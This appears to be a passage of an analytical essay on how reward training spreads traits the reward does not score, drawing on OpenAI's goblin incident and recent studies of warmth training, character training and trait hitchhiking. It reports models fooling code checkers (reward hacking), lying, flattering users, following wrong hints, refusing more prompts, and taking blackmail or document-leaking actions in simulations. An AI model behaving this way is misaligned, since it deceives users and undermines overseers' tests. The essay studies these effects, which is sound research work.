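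Holding agreement at its reference rate might be easier than reaching these targets, because the reference model already produces both kinds of answer at the desired overall frequency. But in reward training the coefficient has to offset the opposing effect of the reward. The right λ also depends on t, and a run that stops early or skips the KL penalty has no exact t. Developers would probably have to measure agreement and adjust the penalty during training.

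## Creature words in ChatGPT

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more often, usually in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes several phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using creature words to reward training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that much of it came from users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This setting added a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message, instructing the model to be a nerdy and playful mentor. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were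 therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

OpenAI then compared training answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problem that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

All of this is OpenAI's own account. The company has not published the answers, their scores, the definition of the reward or the word counts behind the percentages.

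There is a little independent evidence. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an online post, quotes a statement from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, that creature words had also increased in its traffic. The post also describes two very small tests that did not reproduce the habit. Asked ten times for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, but a one-word answer leaves no room for a playful metaphor. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure, but ten answers would miss a habit that shows up in one answer out of 20 about 60% of the time.

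### Did the reward score the words or the playfulness?

OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, as the formula requires. The result is also unlikely to be chance. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, and if the reward were unrelated to creature words, it would favour them in 16 or more of 21 independent datasets only about 1% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the answers with creature words scored.

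The higher scores have two possible explanations. The reward may have scored the creature words themselves, which would make them part of the rewarded feature F. Or it may have scored only playfulness, and the words were a variable N that the reward ignored but that was more common in playful answers.

OpenAI's wording mostly fits the first explanation. The company says it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures" and calls the reward signal "goblin-affine". But its account of how the habit grew fits the second explanation, since it starts with a reward for playful style and adds that some of the rewarded examples contained the words. News reports differ in the same way. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* says the signal accidentally favoured creature metaphors, while Mother Jones wrote that "playful" responses performed better.

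The two explanations imply very different limits on how common goblins can become. Suppose that under the Nerdy prompt, half of the reference model's answers are playful, and goblins appear in 2% of the playful answers and none of the others. If a playful answer earns 1 point and mentioning goblins adds nothing, the tilt can at most double the frequency of goblins, from 1% to 2%. If mentioning goblins adds half a point, they appear in about 75% of answers at t = 10. Real playfulness comes in degrees, so the 2% limit could be higher if goblins are concentrated in the most playful answers.

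Replacing each goblin with an equally playful image that contains no creature, then scoring the answers again, would help to show whether the reward favoured creatures themselves or only playfulness. OpenAI could also check how often goblins appear among equally playful answers before and after training. If the reward scored only playfulness, that frequency should stay the same under the Nerdy prompt, and playful phrases without creatures should also have become more common. OpenAI found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become habits, but both explanations predict this because all four are creatures.

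A reward for the words themselves is possible. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single words as answers to short prompts. Most of the models tended to give common English words higher scores, even after the paper controlled for positive words being more common. This bias would lower the score of a rare word like "goblin", but it shows that reward models can favour words for reasons that have little to do with the quality of an answer.

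### Spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common with that prompt during training, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

The exact optimum doesn't predict this. A system prompt is part of the prompt x, so the same question with and without the Nerdy instructions counts as two prompts, each with its own tilted policy. The Nerdy reward can't tilt the policy on prompts where it doesn't apply. Another reward could have favoured creature words on ordinary prompts, but OpenAI says that the Nerdy reward stood out in its audit and doesn't report how other rewards scored these words.

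Shared parameters offer a simple explanation for the equal proportional growth that OpenAI observed with and without the Nerdy prompt. A language model gives every possible next token a score and makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If training raises the score of "goblin" by log 3 in every context, the word becomes about three times as common wherever it is rare. It might go from 1% to 3% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% elsewhere.

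When both rates grow by the same factor, the ratio between them also stays the same. If ChatGPT's traffic followed this pattern, most of the 78-fold gap must have existed before this training. It could have come from the Nerdy instructions, from earlier training or from the kinds of questions Nerdy users ask. The concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses is therefore weaker evidence that the reward was responsible than it first appears, and the comparison of scores on the same problem is better evidence.

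Researchers have seen similar spread in small models. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that, in a toy model that multiplies single digits, sharing across prompts can suppress or amplify *reward hacking*, the exploitation of a flaw in the reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose checker the model could fool. Every training example had a system prompt describing an expert programmer. Before training, the model never fooled the checker. Afterwards, it did so in 49.8% of answers under the programmer prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. The researchers did not reuse the model's answers as examples, so reward training under one system prompt was enough to cause the spread.

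Zhao, Wu and colleagues also recreated the goblin habit, but by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. Every example mentioned a goblin. They trained on examples with no system prompt, with one of three specific system prompts, or first without a system prompt and then with one.

| Goblin examples | Goblins under the specific prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
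|---|---|---|
| With a specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then a specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the model was trained only with a specific prompt, the habit of mentioning goblins hardly spread to other prompts. This was true even for the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, where the goblin rate was 61.9 points higher than the average under other prompts. But once the model had learned the habit without a system prompt, further training under a specific prompt raised the rate under almost every prompt. The habit at OpenAI may have spread so evenly because ordinary training data already contained goblins. The comparison with OpenAI is loose, since examples that always mention a goblin teach the word much more strongly than a somewhat higher reward does.

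The usual KL penalty can't prevent this spread, because it measures distance from the reference model only on the prompts used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty on answers with no system prompt. When they trained Qwen3-4B on goblin examples under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the added penalty cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. Under the training prompt, the rate was 61.0% with the added penalty and 56.0% without it.

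### The feedback loop

OpenAI describes the growth of the habit as a loop with five steps. The formula covers only the first three.

| Step in OpenAI's account | Role in the formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Playful style earns reward | Input: the rewarded feature F |
| 2. Some rewarded answers contain creature words | Input: part of the link between N and F |
| 3. The words appear more often in the model's answers | Prediction, for the Nerdy prompt only |
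| 4. Developers use the model's answers for SFT | Not covered |
| 5. The model produces the words even more readily | Not covered |

Step 3 follows from step 2 only if creature words were more common in answers with high rewards, which the audit suggests they were.

Step 4 doesn't automatically lead to step 5 either. If developers fine-tune a model on a random sample of its own answers to the same prompts, the sample mentions goblins about as often as the model already does, so on average the frequency doesn't change. It rises only if the examples contain more goblins than the model's current answers to those prompts. This can happen if developers keep the answers with the highest rewards, or if they use answers written under the Nerdy prompt as examples for ordinary prompts. Nerdy answers mention goblins 78 times as often as ordinary ones, so replacing 1% of the ordinary examples with Nerdy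 answers would raise the frequency of goblins among the examples by 77%. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the answers it reused.

Reuse can also raise the limit on how common goblins become in later training. The fine-tuned model becomes the reference model for the next round of reward training. If its playful answers contain more goblins than before, a reward for playfulness alone can make goblins more common than it could the first time. Repeated training with the same reward but without reuse doesn't have this effect, because it leaves the frequency of goblins among equally playful answers unchanged.

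OpenAI also mentions the reuse of model answers in preference data, which could turn a word the reward ignored into one it favours. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores were related to how closely answers matched particular language models' styles. They suggest that reward models may learn to favour styles that are common in their training comparisons. If so, a reward model trained on many of one chatbot's answers could learn to favour that chatbot's habits.

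The evidence for reuse is strongest for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data, and the model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have contributed. Reuse also doesn't easily explain why mentions rose at the same time with and without the Nerdy prompt during training, because reused answers would affect only later training. Shared parameters would have that effect immediately.

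OpenAI's fixes address different parts of this loop. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. That alone should have removed about two thirds of goblin mentions, if the affected users then saw them at the ordinary rate. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction was in a file OpenAI had published with the tool's code. The instruction suppresses the words in one product without changing the model. Filtering changes what a model learns, but another playful habit could spread the same way if a later reward also favours playfulness.

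### Overused words in other models

Chatbots overuse many less conspicuous words, and researchers have tried to find out which stage of training causes this. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. One had only learned to predict text, and the other had also gone through SFT and preference training. The second used the verb "underscore" 29 times as often as the first (124.9 versus 4.3 times per million words).

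Juzek and Ward then showed people pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. In 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more 52.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a difference in reward of only 0.096 points. At t = 10, that would multiply a word's odds by about 2.6, and a 29-fold increase would require t ≈ 35. The difference in reward comes from several words together, so the effect of any one word is probably smaller.

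A direct preference for the words therefore seems too weak to explain the increase. The words may have accompanied a style that raters liked more strongly, and Juzek and Ward acknowledge that such a style could have affected the ratings in their study too. People even seem to have disliked "nuanced", the word whose use grew most. In pairs where the version with more overused words contained it, they chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

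Another possibility is that SFT caused much of the increase. Juzek and Ward considered this unlikely, but their comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. *The One-Word Census* (2026) could separate them for models whose developers had released a version after each stage. It asked models for one-word answers and measured how often each gave the answer most common across all the models in the study. For OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, this share rose from 23% to 54% with SFT. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the variety of its answers very little. The share of one favourite word fell from 14% after SFT to 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning. Some of the increase with SFT occurred because the model had not yet learned to answer questions before that stage.

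The same uncertainty applies to whole phrases. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that preference training causes chatbots to overuse a rhetorical figure in which a speaker corrects a statement for emphasis, but acknowledges inferring this from studies of single words. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a similar construction, "not X but Y", in Mandarin answers. People used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. Ten of 12 open models, which included versions after SFT and after preference training, used it less than 0.5 times. Neither kind of training therefore seems to produce this habit reliably on its own. In the commercial models, it may come from their particular training examples and rewards, which their developers have not released.

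## Personality traits that the reward does not score

A chatbot's personality, such as ChatGPT's Nerdy setting, combines many traits. If a model can answer as several characters, reward training can change how often each character appears, and all of that character's traits become more or less common as a result. A trait's frequency can change this way even if the trait is unrelated to reward within each character.

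### Two characters in one model

Suppose a reference model answers a prompt sometimes as character A and sometimes as character B.

| | Character A | Character B | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Earns the reward | 80% | 40% | 52% |
| Flatters the user | 60% | 10% | 25% |

Within each character, reward and flattery are independent, so A's flattering answers earn the reward as often as its other answers. The reward is 1 or 0 and exp(t) = 9, so a rewarded answer has weight 9 and an unrewarded one has weight 1. A's answers have an average weight of 0.8 · 9 + 0.2 · 1 = 7.4, and B's have 0.4 · 9 + 0.6 · 1 = 4.2. The overall average is Z = 0.3 · 7.4 + 0.7 · 4.2 = 5.16, so A's share rises from 30% to 0.3 · 7.4 / 5.16 = 43.0%.

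Each character flatters as often as before, but A now writes more of the answers. Flattery therefore rises from 25% to 0.430 · 60% + 0.570 · 10% = 31.5%. As t grows, A's share approaches its share of the rewarded answers, 0.24/0.52 = 46.2%, so flattery rises toward a limit of 33.1%.

Flattery and reward have a correlation of 0.19 over all of the model's answers, although the correlation within each character is zero. The overall correlation still has an effect because training can change which character answers. In the earlier example of answer length, the correlation came from mixing different prompts and had no effect, because training can't change which questions people ask.

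When A's share rises by 13 points, every other trait that differs between the characters also becomes more or less common. Each trait's frequency changes by 13 points times the difference in how often the two characters show it. If A used emoji in 90% of its answers and B in 20%, emoji would become 9.1 points more common.

In real training, flattery could pass its ceiling if A's advantage compounded, as the TinyGSM format's advantage may have. A earns the reward twice as often as B, so the odds that A writes an answer would double every round. After four rounds, A would write 87% of the answers, and 54% of all answers would flatter.

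### Training models to sound warmer

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found that a change of tone can come with a change in accuracy. *Nature* published a later version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), which adds a control.

The researchers took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites. The smallest was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the largest was GPT-4o.

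The original models answered 4% to 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases of 4.9 points on trivia and 8.6 points on medical questions.

The warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals when the user stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap was about 7 points when the user gave no opinion, so only about 4 of the 11 points are extra sycophancy as the earlier section defines it. When the user stated a wrong answer and also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

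Ibrahim and colleagues considered several other explanations for the warm models' mistakes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the small Llama model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only lowered the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. The most informative control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Three models trained on these had error rates that ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the conversations and the fine-tuning method don't explain the warm models' mistakes.

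This was supervised training without a reward, so the tilt formula applies only by analogy, with warmth as the rewarded feature and errors as the ignored variable. The analogy assumes that fine-tuning made warm answers more common but did not change the share of wrong answers at each level of warmth. Errors would then increase only if the original model's warm answers to a question were already wrong more often than its cooler ones. Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesise a similar link in the human text that models learn from, where warm language may go together with avoiding disagreement, but they did not measure the link in the original models' answers.

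The assumption may well be false. The warm examples were meant to be as accurate as the replies they replaced, so a model that imitated them perfectly would not have become less accurate than one that imitated the cold rewrites. The extra mistakes must come from how the networks generalised, or from errors that GPT-4o introduced while rewriting. The researchers checked only 50 of the warm rewrites. The fine-tuned models may also be warmer than almost anything the originals wrote, in which case a tilt would have few such answers to reweight.

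Some of the results fit the analogy. If warm answers contain more errors, making cold answers more common should reduce errors. It did for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but hardly at all for the other two. Instructing the original models to be warm, with no extra training, also increased errors in some cases, by as much as 14 points for a Qwen model when the user stated a false belief. Warmth and errors therefore seem to have been already linked in that model before the warmth training. But because an instruction changes the prompt, a more direct test would compare the warmth of an original model's right and wrong answers to the same question.

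### Preferences and lying after character training

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied what reward training does to a character that a model has already learned. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. Different versions of the model learned different reasons for the rules. After learning the rules, the models almost always chose the favoured cheeses and picked American companies over foreign ones, which the original model had rarely done.

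They then gave the models further reward training with GRPO, mostly to see whether rewards for breaking the rules would undo the character. Some runs rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as maths problems, and others used programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating. As a control, they trained two of the models on ordinary bug fixing, where the models could not earn the reward by editing the tests because the researchers restored them before grading each attempt.

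| Reason given for the rules | Lying before | Lying after bug fixing | Lying after cheatable tasks | Chose American company after bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The constitution assigns them | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% | 59.5% |
| They serve American interests | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% | 77.0% |

The lying rates come from MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. Lying rose by 6.6 points in the first model and 4.5 in the second after bug fixing. The second model lied more after bug fixing than after the tasks that let it cheat.

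The bug-fixing results come from one run per model, so we don't know how much they would vary if the researchers repeated the training. Other results in the study varied a great deal between runs. After two runs of the first model on the cheatable tasks, one version chose the listed cheese in 359 of 360 questions and the other in 46.4%. Both runs had the same reward and starting model, and therefore the same exact optimum, so a correlated shift can't explain the difference between them. The smaller changes in lying might also be chance, although lying may vary less between runs than the cheese preference does.

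A second control kept the set-up that had rewarded harmful answers but replaced the maths-style harmful requests with harmless ones. The models still chose the listed cheese 90.0–99.7% of the time, but chose the American company only 18.8–89.0%. The second range is wide partly because some runs began before the last stage of character training.

The two preferences changed by different amounts, which is evidence against a simple change of character. The original model's character rarely chose the listed cheese. If training had brought that character back in some answers, a cheese preference of 90% or more would mean that at most about a tenth of the answers came from it. The preference for America should then also have fallen by about a tenth, but in some runs it fell much further. A model with more than two characters could lose one preference and keep the other, but nobody has shown that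 this happened.

The reward for harmful answers seems to have made harmful actions, such as blackmail and leaking documents, more common in simulated workplace tasks. Their rate was 6 to 11 points higher after training with this reward than after the harmless version, and after the bug-fixing control it was no higher than before. The preference for America, however, eroded even without a reward for breaking the rules.

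The exact formula predicts no change in the preference for America after training on bug fixing, because the reward applies only to requests to fix bugs. As with goblins outside the Nerdy prompt, the change has to come from parameters that the network uses both for those requests and for others. Khursheed and colleagues report no correlation between reward and either lying or the preference for America in the starting models, so their results are not yet evidence of a correlated shift.

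### Rewarding beneficial traits

Desirable traits can also spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reward-training data with invented conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

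They compared this model with one that had received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The model with the new conversations scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built independently. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points, though its scores were significantly worse on three. In another run, where the new conversations covered only health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. One of these tests whether a model avoids cheating on impossible programming tasks, and the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

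The rewards mattered more than the conversations. Scores improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations when the researchers rewarded beneficial traits, but on none when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness. However, the error bars reflect variation between evaluation samples, not between repeated training runs.

Most of these evaluations measure something close to the rewarded traits in new situations, so they provide little evidence about traits the reward ignored. Refusal is a better candidate for such a trait. The model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% of everyday requests, while the comparison model refused 13.2% and 1.5%. The reward may have scored caution directly, or refusals may have been more common among the reference model's high-scoring answers. Refusals don't explain the other gains, since the model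 still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only answers to prompts that neither model refused.

Jagadeesh and colleagues connect their work to the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues, according to which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them. If the rewards had selected a more conscientious character, the gains outside health would make sense. But the two-character calculation depends on how often each character earned the reward before training, which Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't measure.

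The paper reports correlations across different models, not between a trait and reward within one model. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of 0.107. Newer models may score higher on several evaluations simply because developers worked on all the problems they test.

### A study that measured the correlation first

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) measured how features of a model's internal activity, rather than personality traits, correlated with reward before training. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school word problems, using GRPO and rewarding only correctness. Before training, they used a sparse autoencoder to choose 15 features: the five most positively correlated with reward, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation.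 For each feature, they scored an answer by the feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text.

A feature's score for the same text can change during training, which would break the assumption that an answer's properties stay fixed. The researchers avoided this by reading the features at the twelfth layer and training only later layers. The average score could then change only if the model wrote different answers.

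Over three training runs, the features with positive correlations generally grew stronger and those with negative correlations generally grew weaker. The other five changed temporarily in some cases but ended close to where they started. These results support the formula's prediction about direction more directly than the warmth, character-training or beneficial-trait results do. However, the correlations seem to combine answers to different problems, so some may reflect how hard the problems were.

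The timing fits the formula less well. The features stopped changing after three to five of the 20 training steps, but accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Under the formula, with a reward of 0 or 1, every extra point of accuracy on a problem should move a feature's average by the same amount. The later gains may have come from problems where right and wrong answers had similar features. Or the first few steps may have taught the model something specific, such as how to present its result, that accounted for most of the original correlation.

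Soubki and colleagues put more weight on a different result, which came from applying Price's equation to single steps of training. They treated the growth of each answer's probability as its fitness, and their estimates correlated at 0.98 with the changes they observed. But the equation uses each answer's actual growth, not its reward, so it would also hold if the trait had drifted for an unrelated reason. They accept that it accounts for changes only after they happen.

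### Following wrong hints when only correctness counts

The same researchers also tested whether a reward for correctness can make a model agree with false suggestions. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time across different runs. Only the correct option earned the reward. The researchers then tested the trained models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions.

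Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. In the runs where suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, and in a run without suggestions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect on the answers at the end of training.

This contradicts the exact formula, under which an accurate check of the answer can't make a model more sycophantic. The small network probably couldn't do the arithmetic well enough to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. If so, it had to treat both alike. When half the suggestions are right, following all of them earns the reward 50% of the time, while guessing among four options earns it 25% of the time. When only 25% of the suggestions are right, following them is no better than guessing, which matches the result.

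A correlation pooled over different prompts can therefore change a network's behaviour if the network can't tell those prompts apart. In the same way, a verifiable reward could make a chatbot more sycophantic if the users in its training data are usually right and the chatbot can't recognise when they are wrong.

### Traits that never appear in the training answers

A trait can also spread through shared parameters when no training answer expresses it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two small models with GRPO to write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same starting model, given a favourite animal by a system prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The rules for the lists excluded the animals' names.

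The researchers ran the training in pairs, using a judge that preferred a different animal in each run, and compared the resulting models. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, list type and animals, the model's preference moved significantly towards the judge's animal. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

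The shifts were small. In four combinations with a Llama model and fine-tuned judges, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by 4% to 18% between the paired runs, and the animals the model chose hardly changed.

A list of numbers doesn't state a favourite animal, so a tilt can't act through a correlation between reward and stated preference. Kim and Choi therefore measured a different correlation before training. For each list, they estimated how much making that list more likely would also shift the model's preference between the animals. They then checked whether the lists that one judge scored higher than the other judge did were also the ones that would move the model towards that judge's animal.

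Combinations with almost no such correlation showed no transfer, but many with a clear positive correlation showed no significant transfer either. The size of the correlation also predicted the size of the shift poorly. In one group of six, the largest shift occurred where the correlation was weakest.

A similar measurement could help explain why bug fixing weakened the preference for America. Researchers would collect many attempts at each bug from the starting model and estimate how reinforcing each attempt would change the model's choices between companies. If reinforcing successful attempts moved those choices away from America more than reinforcing failed ones did, the reward could have caused the drift even though no bug fix mentions a company. If it didn't, and repeated runs drifted in different directions, chance would be the more likely explanation.
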